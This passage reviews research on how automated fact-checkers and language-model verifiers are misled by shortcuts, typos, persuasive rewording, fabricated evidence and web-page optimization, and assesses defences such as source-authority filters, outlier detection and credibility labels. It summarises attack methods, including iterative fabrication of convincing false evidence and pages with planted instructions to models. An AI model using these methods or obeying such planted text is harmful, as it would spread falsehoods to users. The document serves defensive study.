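Before ChatGPT was released, the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (August 2022) had already listed overlap, position and style as shortcuts, alongside negation words. Misleading evidence was also a known problem. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022) describes planting false documents in the collections searched by systems built for FEVER and two scientific datasets. Every system's performance dropped sharply, even with small amounts of false material, and machine-written documents misled the systems more than human-written ones.

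Word patterns also persist in newer datasets. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tests a simple classifier that uses only the words of the claim, weighted by rarity. It beat random guessing on all four datasets in macro-F1, which weights each verdict label equally. The margin ranged from 6.5 points on SciFact, which has expert-written claims, to 26.7 on ClimateCheck, which has climate claims from social media.

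Some of that margin reflects patterns that also hold outside the dataset. A climate claim containing the word "hoax", for instance, may well be false wherever it appears. But on ClimateCheck the simple classifier scored 59.5, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.8 when prompted with the claim alone. Llama presumably contains far more knowledge about the climate, so the classifier's advantage probably came from learning patterns specific to the dataset, including when its annotators tended to choose "not enough evidence".

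A prompted language model can bypass the evidence in its own way, by using its stored knowledge. When Bakke and Heggelund gave Llama 3.1 claims without documents, it answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest.

Negation can still affect language models that have not been fine-tuned for the task. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), using a task close to fact-checking in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They added an irrelevant true statement containing a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 53.1%. Reasoning step by step reduced the loss to 23 points for GPT-4 and 7.5 for Gemini-Pro.

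The negative word may not be the only cause. The first sentence doesn't mention colours, so a model could reasonably decide that it doesn't imply the longer second sentence. Adding "and green is green" in the same place would have shown how much of the loss came from the extra clause.

GPT-4 did avoid another old shortcut. It recognised every time that a sentence like "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer", although the two share nearly all their words. Llama 2 70B recognised this only 40.7% of the time. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results do not show whether current models would take either shortcut.

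### The same edits on both kinds of verifier

Few studies test fine-tuned verifiers and language models on the same altered inputs. *FactEval* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) compares a fine-tuned BERT with three prompted language models on 9,999 FEVER claims, divided equally among the three verdicts. It applies 16 kinds of edit to the claims and leaves the evidence unchanged. The table shows accuracy for some of the edits.

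| Edit to the claim | BERT, fine-tuned | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 57.4% |
| Contractions written out | 81.8% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 47.3% |
| "and true is true" added three times | 80.3% | 74.1% | 66.5% | 44.7% |
| Typing errors | 75.0% | 72.1% | 67.0% | 44.2% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 71.9% | 70.4% | 65.7% | 39.1% |
| Heavy use of lookalikes, such as 3 for E | 48.7% | 50.9% | 46.6% | 37.5% |

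Typing errors lowered BERT's accuracy by 19 points, compared with about 5 for Gemma and 6 for Mistral. This suggests that the weakness is smaller in those two models, which were trained as assistants. Llama 3, which was tested without that training, lost 13 points from a much lower starting accuracy. BERT was still the most accurate after most of the edits, so the language models' smaller losses did not make them better verifiers.

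BERT's losses also look suspicious. Its accuracy fell by 12 points when the only edit changed words like "didn't" to "did not", and by about as much when numbers were written as words. Neither edit should affect many claims, so something else in the test may have lowered all of BERT's scores on edited claims. Typing errors lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 points from its score with contractions written out, compared with 3 to 4 points for each of the two assistant models. The assistant models still lost less, but the gap is much smaller.

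Heavy use of lookalike characters still hurt every model's performance. Step-by-step reasoning didn't protect the models from typing errors either. These errors lowered Gemma's score by 9 points and Mistral's by nearly 8 when the models reasoned first.

Other results suggest that the two kinds of verifier are similarly sensitive to crude edits. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, synonyms, swapped words and altered characters lowered a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's score on FEVER by roughly 4 to 9 points when it had the correct evidence. The prompted version's score fell by about as much. The score of RoBERTa, a much smaller fine-tuned model, fell by 1 to 10 points.

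Persuasive rewriting caused larger losses. When a language model rewrote the claims using techniques such as slogans, vague wording and appeals to popularity, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 76.4% for RoBERTa, from 90.3% to 76.1% for the fine-tuned Llama, and from 91.4% to 76.0% for a fine-tuned Mistral. Some of these errors may come from the test design rather than the verifiers. The rewriting sometimes removed details, turning "50 days" into "approximately one and a half months", and the verifiers had to answer true or false, with no option for insufficient evidence.

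An attacker who searches for a damaging edit may do better against a larger model. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compares attacks on BERT and on fine-tuned versions of Gemma, using FEVER and three other tasks. The attacker can try any number of edits and sees the verifier's score each time. A successful attack scores higher the closer the edited text stays to the original in meaning and spelling. Attacks on Gemma scored up to 27% higher than attacks on BERT. This doesn't contradict the FactEval results, because FactEval's edits were random and its Gemma model wasn't fine-tuned for the task.

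None of these edits tests for a shortcut in the way the symmetric FEVER pairs did. Typing errors are no more common in false claims than in true ones, so losing accuracy to them shows sensitivity to noise rather than reliance on a misleading pattern. Attacks on evidence are also less studied. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 attacks, of which 38 changed the claim, 13 the evidence and two both. They note that tests of language model verifiers had covered only handcrafted changes to claims. Later experiments tested language models with changes to source labels, repetition and order, but did not include fine-tuned verifiers like BERT.

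### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested fine-tuned and prompted verifiers on the same changes to claim wording and evidence. Such an experiment would need three verifiers: a fine-tuned BERT, a prompted language model, and the same language model fine-tuned on BERT's training data. Comparing the two versions of the language model would separate the effect of training from the effects of size and design.

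The claims would be about invented people and places, so that a model could not answer from stored knowledge. They would follow the symmetric design of Tal Schuster and colleagues, in which the claim alone does not predict the verdict. Writing the pairs by hand would be slow, but Liu and colleagues describe a Chinese set that GPT-4 generated. A fine-tuned verifier's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 57.8% on that set.

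Every claim would have two documents that disagree. For half the claims, one document would quote an official record that settles the matter. For the other half, neither document would have better support, and the correct verdict would be "not enough evidence". The second half matters because a decisive record could hide the effect of weaker cues. BERT would also need training examples with two documents; otherwise, the unfamiliar format could explain its errors.

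To test lexical cues, the experimenter would express the same fact with and without a negation, for example "did not play in the final" and "missed the final". Edits to the evidence would swap the documents' order, duplicate one of them, exchange their publishers' names, or add a sentence repeating the claim. Each cue would favour the correct and the incorrect document equally often. As controls, the experimenter would run the prompt once with a harmless sentence added and once more unchanged.

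The training data should vary too. In one version, a cue would agree with the correct verdict 80% of the time, and in another, 50%. Song and colleagues used a similar design with invented shops. A preference that appears only after training on the 80% version is a learned shortcut. One that remains after training on the 50% version probably comes from the model's earlier training or its architecture.

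The main measure would be accuracy when a cue favours the correct verdict minus accuracy when the cue opposes that verdict. With 1,000 claims, if reversing the cue switched 15% of verdicts between correct and incorrect, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point gap. "Replacing" would be the right word if BERT followed negations but not copies or publishers' names, and the prompted language model did the reverse. If the fine-tuned language model also followed negations, the old weakness would have come from training on labelled claims, and a developer could bring it back by fine-tuning a newer model.

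## What an adversary can do with these cues

Anyone who publishes a web page controls its text. The publisher can repeat a likely question in the first sentence, add references or call a source verified, all with almost no effort. The publisher has less control over the source label. They can put an invented agency's name on the page or imitate a newspaper, but a system that builds its labels from web addresses will still show the page's real address. Planting copies of a claim takes more work, since the search has to find several of them. The publisher can influence a passage's position only through the search ranking, and not at all if the system shuffles its passages.

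The cues with the largest effects in experiments are not always the most useful to an attacker. A second copy of a table changed the answers of all 13 models that Jakob Schuster and colleagues tested, but the researchers put both copies into the prompt themselves, which an attacker may not be able to do.

*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues published methods of editing a page so that AI systems use it more. It sorts the edits by the part of the page that changes, the kind of change and the cue it targets. At least six of the methods are meant to make a page look more authoritative or credible. The catalogue does not cover whether the edits work.

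### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Herun Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker writes all the evidence. (Herun Wan is not the Wan who led the ConflictingQA study.) They built their dataset, MisBelief, from verified news articles in eight fields, including health, technology and sport. GPT-4.1 turned the articles into false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradict the facts, and medium ones mix accurate context with invented details. Hard claims stay close to the article but change its conclusion by shifting the logic slightly or leaving out context. The dataset has 4,800 claims, 200 per level in each field.

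GPT-4.1 also fabricated the evidence iteratively. It drafted several pieces supporting a claim, checked them for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote them to remove the conflicts while keeping the false conclusion. The tested models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows their average ratings of the hard claims.

| Model | Claim alone | First drafts | One round of rewriting | Three rounds |
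|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

Herun Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93.0% in belief. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale starting at 1. GPT-5's score rose from 1.94 to 3.91, an increase of about 102%, but the same change on a scale from 0 to 4 would be an increase of about 210%. The change is clearer in points. GPT-5 moved about 2 points out of a possible 4, from disbelief to belief.

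The first drafts moved no model's average by more than 0.22 points and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Most of the rise came with the first round of rewriting, which changed both what the evidence claimed and how it sounded, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone, claimed authority or any other single cue. The rewriting was designed to remove conflicts with known facts, and that is the most likely cause. The amount of evidence mattered less than the rewriting. A single piece that had gone through three rounds raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%, and each further piece added less than the one before.

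Qwen-turbo did worse with reasoning, rating the hard claims 4.05 compared with 3.36 without it. Herun Wan and colleagues suspect that reasoning models prioritize the coherence of the story they are given over their stored knowledge. Reasoning models were less affected than most when Zhao and colleagues changed the order of the evidence, so resistance to one cue may not protect a model against a well-constructed lie.

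The effect extended beyond claims that GPT-4.1 had invented to false claims from 16 existing datasets, on which GPT-5's average rose from 1.65 to 3.14 after five rounds. Fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions in a test with 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated.

### How much should the models have believed?

Experts also found the evidence convincing, judging 89.5% of it credible and rating it 3.79 out of 5 on average. A careful reader who cannot check a leaked report may reasonably believe a claim somewhat more after reading the report, so some of the change in the models' ratings may be justified.

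How much a model should raise its rating of a claim depends on how often evidence like this accompanies true claims and how often false ones. The main experiment used only false claims, so it can't show whether the models raised their ratings by the right amount. Suppose one model raises its rating by 2 points for false claims and 3 for true ones, while another raises it by 2 for both. Only the first distinguishes true claims from false ones to some degree, but both would get the same score on MisBelief. The experts also rated the evidence and not the claims, so nobody knows whether it would have changed their own beliefs as much.

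A model should be able to reject many of the easy claims from stored knowledge, so a rise in their ratings is harder to excuse. GPT-5's average rating of these claims rose from 1.19 to 2.86, still just below the midpoint of the scale.

### Warnings about intent

Herun Wan and colleagues also propose a defence. An analyst model reads each piece of evidence, infers what it is meant to achieve, and places a warning in front of it. The model that judges the claim then reads the warning and the evidence.

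With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's rating of the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, and a real defender might not have the attacker's model. The rating fell only to 3.37 with GPT-5 as the analyst and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5 72B. All three ratings are well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave the claims without evidence.

It is also doubtful that the analyst detects deception. To show that intent is recognisable, the team had GPT-5 sort the fabricated evidence into direct support for the claim, indirect support and opposition, and it classed about 99% as support. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports that claim, so this test shows only that GPT-5 can recognise a document's stance. The main results for the warnings cover only fabricated evidence, so a warning might make a model discount a genuine article just as much. The defence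 would then be little better than telling the model to discount all evidence.

### When an honest document is present

On the web, a fabricated page usually has to compete with accurate ones. The first study in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested six language models on health questions, using eight types of document and three ways of framing the question. Helpful documents brought the models' answers close to full agreement with the correct ones, while documents generated from scratch to mislead could bring agreement close to zero. But adding one helpful document to a set of misleading ones improved the answers substantially.

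In the second study, five models judged scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours that journalists had investigated. The models often reversed their verdicts when the stance of the evidence flipped, and document order also affected the verdicts. The thesis treats these reversals as a sign that models reproduce a document's stance without assessing its credibility. That reading is harsh when the prompt contains only one document, because a verifier should change its verdict when its only evidence changes. The unstable verdicts on pairs of conflicting documents are better evidence of a weakness.

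In both studies, documents generated to mislead did more damage than harmful documents that already existed. A test built from misinformation collected on the web may therefore underestimate the damage a deliberate attacker could do. The models were more robust on COVID-19 than on general health questions, perhaps because their training data included so much about the disease.

The benefit of one helpful document resembles a result from MillStone, where a single dissenting argument almost eliminated a model's opposition to the Affordable Care Act. So an attacker who gets a false page into the prompt may achieve little if accurate pages get in too. The attacker can easily keep them out if nobody else has written about the claim, but not if many outlets have covered it.

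### Persuasive wording in the claim

An attacker can reword the claim, for example in a social media post, without changing the evidence. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* uses 15 persuasion techniques to reword claims. The losses of 14 to 18 points on FEVER mentioned earlier for the fine-tuned verifiers are averages over all 15. The researchers also simulated an attacker who sees the verifier's scores for all 15 versions of a claim and submits the most damaging one. Accuracy then fell to between 12.7% and 16.4% for three fine-tuned verifiers and to 15.3% for a prompted Llama-3-8B, even though all four had the correct evidence.

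These worst-case figures probably exaggerate the weakness. In a manual check of 30 rewritten claims per technique, the original verdict still held for about 90%, and most of the others had become too vague to verify, a verdict the verifiers could not give. If such faults occur independently, the chance that at least one of 15 versions is faulty is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. An attacker who picks the version that causes an error will tend to pick a faulty one.

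The error that helps someone spreading falsehoods, a false claim passing as true, was the less common one. The table shows how often rewriting overturned a correct verdict by RoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned verifiers, when the model had the correct evidence.

| Dataset | Error | Average over techniques | Worst of 15 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | False claim accepted | 7.0% | 75.9% |
| FEVER | True claim rejected | 39.2% | 100% |
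| FEVEROUS | False claim accepted | 3.9% | 43.4% |
| FEVEROUS | True claim rejected | 44.9% | 99.9% |

Vague wording was the most effective way to get false claims accepted, succeeding 38% of the time on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. Repeating parts of the claim came next, at 25% and 10%. An appeal to authority worked on 35% of FEVER claims when RoBERTa had no evidence but on only 7% when it did. This drop within a single verifier suggests that good evidence makes an appeal to authority much less effective. The phrase "verified source" had a far larger effect in Kumar and Chopra's experiment, where the model had no evidence that settled the question, though the verifiers and the wording also differed.

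Vague claims also make evidence harder to find, because they lack the names and numbers that a search engine would match. Recall here is the share of the correct Wikipedia pages that appeared among the first five results. Averaged over the two datasets, vague wording lowered recall by 54 points for a search that matches words and by 44 for the dense retriever Contriever. Repetition lowered it by only 6 and 2 points, respectively, because the original search terms were still there.

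### Rewriting pages for commercial gain

Businesses also study many of the same cues, legally, to get AI search tools to quote their pages. Rewriting pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimization. It has produced more evidence about the cues than the attacks have, but most of that evidence concerns how prominently an answer uses a page, not whether the model treats the page's claims as true.

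Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term. In their main experiment, GPT-3.5 answered each query from the top five Google results. The team picked one of the five pages at random, rewrote it with each of nine methods in turn, and measured its visibility in the answer:

visibility = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|), summed over sentences s that cite the page, divided by the total number of words in the answer

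Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is the sentence's position, and |S| is the number of sentences in the answer. A page therefore scores highly if the sentences citing it contain many words, especially near the beginning of the answer. When a sentence cites several pages, its word count is split equally among them.

Adding references, quotations and statistics worked best. Aggarwal and colleagues report visibility gains of up to 40%, or up to 37% on the commercial search tool Perplexity. If five pages contributed equally to an answer, each would have a share of about 20%, and a 40% gain would raise one page's share to about 28%. A critical survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the largest relative gain on one measure in one configuration.

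References had no effect on win rates in ConflictingQA. Both results can be right, because visibility is different from convincingness. Statistics and quotations give the model more to repeat, but an answer can quote a page at length and still reach the opposing page's conclusion.

### Rules learned from the engines

AutoGEO, a later system, learns what to change in a page by comparing pairs of pages that contributed very different shares of the same answer (Yujiang Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*). A language model suggests why one page did better, and the system combines thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules for each engine. The lists for engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%. All three lists included citing credible sources, keeping a neutral tone, stating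 the conclusion first and organising the text under headings.

A model then rewrote one page per question according to the rules. The table shows the rewritten page's average share of the answer, adjusted for position.

| Engine | Research questions, original | Rewritten | Shopping questions, original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 43.8% | 18.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.5% | 35.5% | 18.3% | 30.6% |
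| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.2% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 23.5% |

A model's explanation of why a page did well may be wrong, but each rule raised visibility when the team tested it alone on the Gemini engine. Adding references by Aggarwal and colleagues' method barely helped on that engine, giving a share of 21.1% on research questions, compared with 27.8% for polishing the prose.

Length may account for some of the gain. In a later experiment by another team, pages rewritten with AutoGEO's rules were 2.2 times as long as the originals, which gave the engine more to quote. But length doesn't explain all of it, because rewriting that cut pages to about half their length also raised their share, from 20.0% to 23.4%.

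Yujiang Wu and colleagues compared AutoGEO, their rewriting method, with two attacks that plant instructions to the model inside a page. On Gemini, the attacks raised the page's share of answers to research questions to about 31%, compared with 43.8% for AutoGEO. A filter can look for planted instructions, but AutoGEO's changes are harder to detect because a neutral tone and clear headings look like good writing.

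### Does rewriting work outside the laboratory?

In *C-SEO Bench*, however, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that most rewriting methods had little effect, and that moving a document to a better place in the prompt helped far more. They tested methods including several from Aggarwal and colleagues on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. The queries covered three kinds of question answering and three kinds of product recommendation.

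The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Puerto and colleagues recorded how early the answer cited a document rather than how much it said about it. Rewriting a page could lead the answer to discuss it at greater length without citing it any earlier. A model that discusses its documents in order will also cite the first one first, regardless of content, which gives prompt position an advantage on this measure. The benchmark also predates AutoGEO, the method with the larger gains, and so does not test it.

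The shares of an answer add up to 100%, so one page can gain only at the expense of others. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond the Vacuum* by rewriting between zero and four of a page's four rivals. An unedited page's share was 20.0% when no rival had changed and averaged 18.0% across these conditions. When all four rivals were rewritten, a page's share ended up below 20.0% whichever single rewriting strategy it used. A business that leaves its page alone does even worse, so the incentive to rewrite remains after most of the benefit has gone.

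Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of strategies. Pages rewritten this way averaged 29.9% across the levels of competition, but a language model's rating of their faithfulness was 4.90, compared with 8.29 for unedited pages. The researchers note that this rating can't distinguish inventions from accurate additions. Someone publishing a fabricated page would not have to worry about that difference, as a company would.

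Most of these experiments also leave out the search step. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers usually hold the set of retrieved documents fixed, so they don't test whether a search would find the rewritten page. Sourirajan and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, SAGEO Arena, in which strategies that worked in isolation often failed once pages had to get through retrieval and re-ranking. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's web search, found that ChatGPT does not always cite the pages it retrieves. The study recommends checking the queries that ChatGPT actually runs and repeating each test.

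An attacker who fabricates a page succeeds only if the fact-checking system finds the page, uses it and accepts its claims as true. Research on page rewriting mostly measures whether the system uses a page, and MisBelief measures whether it accepts the claims.

### Two cases from real search tools

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described an experiment that covered all three steps. On his personal website, he published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the ranking, but Claude did not.

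The page matched the question closely, so relevance presumably helped the search tools find it. The chatbots' answers sometimes included a warning that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire. For a while, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. This informal observation hints that a page's claims about itself can sway a chatbot, but there were hardly any other pages on the subject to contradict his, which explains the result at least as well as any cue in the text.

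The second case, the Pravda network, is much larger. It is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims, and it published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that it had questioned ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. About a third of the answers repeated the false claims.

Repetition is an obvious possible cause, given the number of articles, but NewsGuard did not compare claims that had many copies with similar claims that had few, and some answers may have come from the chatbots' training data rather than a search. Later in 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues questioned four chatbots for *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda websites in 8%. The two teams asked different questions, which could explain much of the difference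 from NewsGuard's results. In the later study, the references appeared mainly in answers to questions on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, and the researchers blame this shortage of reliable pages more than deliberate manipulation.

Neither case shows that a particular cue caused the error, because neither included a comparison of pages that differed in only one feature. A shortage of accurate pages is the better-supported explanation for both, and is consistent with the Waterloo finding that one helpful document can offset much of the harm from several misleading ones.

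## Defences that check the source or the use of evidence

Some defences target a single cue. Shuffling the passages deals with position, training a model to ignore copies deals with repetition, and removing an authority direction deals with claims of verification. Other defences address the more general problem that a verifier often fails to distinguish which documents deserve weight. They act before the model reads the documents, while it reads them, or during training.

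### Rating websites before the model reads

A system can drop passages from doubtful websites before they reach the verifier, but it needs a rating for each website. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested whether language models can supply these ratings. They built three datasets:

- DomainAuth has 10,000 web domains, each with a PageRank score from 0 to 9. PageRank gives a page a higher score when other important pages link to it.
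- EntityAuth has 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, scored by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about them.
- RAGAuth has 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each comes with ten web documents from a mix of high- and low-PageRank sites.

Five open models rated the domains. The team compared the models' rankings with PageRank using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. When each prompt listed ten domain names and the model scored each one, Qwen3 32B reached a ρ of 0.74 and Llama 3 8B reached 0.66. Adding text from the web pages lowered these figures to 0.63 and 0.27.

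The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which describes this harm as consistent. The text made almost no difference when Qwen3 32B rated one domain at a time, and it raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 52% to 84% when that model had to choose between two domains with nearly equal PageRank. Yao and colleagues suspect that seeing several pages at once dilutes a model's attention and draws it towards style. The length of the prompt alone could also explain the drop.

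The team then used the ratings as a filter. A model scored the ten documents for each RAGAuth question, and only the three with the highest scores went into the prompt. The authority filter used only the web addresses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All ten documents | Three most relevant | Three most useful | Three from top-rated sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
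| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

Filtering by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points. Filtering by relevance lowered it for four of the five models, which fits the earlier evidence that a page can match a question closely and still be wrong. The gain from filtering by authority may be smaller on ordinary search results, because the team chose subjects on which low-authority sites may give plausible but wrong answers, and deliberately included both high- and low-authority sites.

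PageRank and counts of Wikipedia pages measure prominence, not correctness. A song with pages in forty languages is no more reliable than one with pages in two, so the rankings show only that models recognise what is well known. RAGAuth is the only one of the three datasets that tests whether recognising this helps a model reach correct answers. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected specialist blog may have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator even though it offers more expertise on its subject.

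The main drawback of filtering by authority is therefore that it can remove correct information from obscure sources. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives two examples from a Llama model. The model rated one website low because it couldn't find information about the site. This matched the rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, but the same reasoning would count against any new or little-known website. The model also gave the Witney Gazette only a medium rating because the paper appeared to be a local news site, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it as highly credible. If a claim is about Witney, a strict filter might remove the only newspaper that covered the story.

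A gentler method ranks doubtful passages lower instead of deleting them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability value for its type of source. For example, a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.6 and a reliability value of 0.9 scores 0.54, so it ranks above a blog post with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability value of 0.5, which scores 0.45. The paper tests only attacks in which the source type reveals which documents have low credibility. A forgery labelled as a trusted type would get that type's higher reliability value.

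### Looking for passages that don't fit

Another kind of filter compares a passage with the other search results, regardless of who published it. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, built one called GLAD to find fabricated evidence. They first had the model Gemma 3 12B write five misleading passages for each training claim in two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick leave. One passage written against it cited a supposed report by the National Employment Law Project, and another said that internal audits had found no record of such a campaign.

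The fabricated passages made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but up to 35.2% of what the search returned. GLAD takes 20 retrieved sentences and keeps the 10 least suspicious. Its first test measures how closely each sentence resembles the others:

coh(i) = average over all j ≠ i of cos(v_i, v_j)

Here v_i is the list of numbers that represents sentence i, and the cosine is higher for more similar sentences. A sentence with a low average is suspicious. The second test sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and treats the largest group as genuine. Sentences count as more suspicious if they are in small groups or their vocabulary is far from the largest group's. GLAD gives the two tests equal weight.

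The table shows the effect on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrong and missed uses of each verdict. Recovery is the share of lost F1 that GLAD restored.

| Dataset and search model | Clean | Contaminated | With GLAD | Recovery | Fabricated sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 138.8% | 85% |
| RAWFC, GTE-Qwen2 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 72.0% | 86% |
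| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 73.4% | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, GTE-Qwen2 | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 80.1% | 70% |

The recovery rates for RAWFC mean little, because the attack lowered scores by only about 0.04 and scores varied by up to 0.05 between training runs. The LIAR-RAW results are stronger, since the attack halved F1 there. GLAD discards half of the sentences, so its removal rates should be compared with the roughly 50% of fabricated sentences that a random choice would remove. The vocabulary test alone removed only 17% to 27% of the fabricated sentences, so it mostly discarded genuine evidence, but it improved the results when combined with the first test.

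Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the evidence used to train the verifier and kept the test evidence clean. The experiment therefore shows that GLAD can protect a verifier's training, but not that it would catch a fabricated page when somebody checks a new claim. They name three further limits. First, one model wrote all the fabricated passages. Second, the simulated attacker knew nothing about GLAD, and a real one could copy the vocabulary of the genuine evidence. Third, the verifier was DeBERTa, a fine-tuned successor to BERT, and a language model verifier might respond differently. The second limit looks serious because RAGDefender, an older filter with a reported detection rate of 94% against cruder attacks, found only 27% to 38% of these passages.

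On clean evidence, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs. That average could still hide a loss of good evidence that disagrees with the rest. Suppose a search returns three copies of a false press release and two independent, correct reports. The copies have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and 0.6 with the reports, and the reports have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. Each copy's average similarity to the other documents is then 0.8, and each report's is 0.65, so GLAD's first test would treat the correct reports as suspect. The copies would probably also form the largest vocabulary group.

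GLAD thus defends against well-written fabrications as long as they are a minority, but it could favour false claims over true ones if the false claims are repeated often enough. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption when it estimates a document's credibility from its agreement with other documents.

### Credibility labels in the prompt

A system can also keep every document and tell the model how far to trust each one. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. They combined three considerations:

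credibility = min( max( R − floor(T / threshold), 1 ), S )

R is the document's relevance and S the reliability of its source, both on a scale from 1 to 3. T is the document's age, and the threshold is how long news on the subject stays current. A highly relevant article from a reliable newspaper starts at 3, but drops to 2 if it is slightly older than the threshold. Because the formula takes the lower of R and S, a reliable source can't make up for low relevance.

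One test used 480 news questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25%. In the hardest version, three quarters of the articles for each question were fakes written by language models. The last column shows models that the team trained to use the labels.

| Model | No labels | Labels | Low-credibility documents discarded | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.1% | 40.8% | 29.1% | – |
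| Vicuna 7B | 22.9% | 27.9% | 21.5% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 22.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 19.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 17.9% | 48.3% |

Labels helped GPT-3.5 considerably, but the Llama models barely used them before further training. The team trained the Llama models on explanations, written by GPT-3.5, that referred to the labels and led to the correct answer. The labels account for only part of the improvement, since Llama 2 7B reached roughly 35% after training on similar data without labels or explanations.

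The low scores after discarding documents are surprising, because the formula gives every fake a low label, and the questions should have been easy with only the real article left. The filter probably also discarded some real articles, which had low labels because the search system rated them as less relevant. On questions about recent events, discarding raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 76.9%, compared with 67.3% with labels. Discarding can therefore be the better choice when the ratings are good, but with labels the model can still use a real article that was wrongly given a low rating.

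To measure the effect of inaccurate labels, Pan and colleagues replaced the search system's labels with perfect ones. The trained Llama 2 7B improved from 34.0% to 62.6% and from 56.2% to 69.8% on two sets of questions that require several facts. On a third dataset, of ambiguous questions, it gained less than a point. The perfect labels marked exactly the passages that supported the answer, so they helped more than any realistic source rating could.

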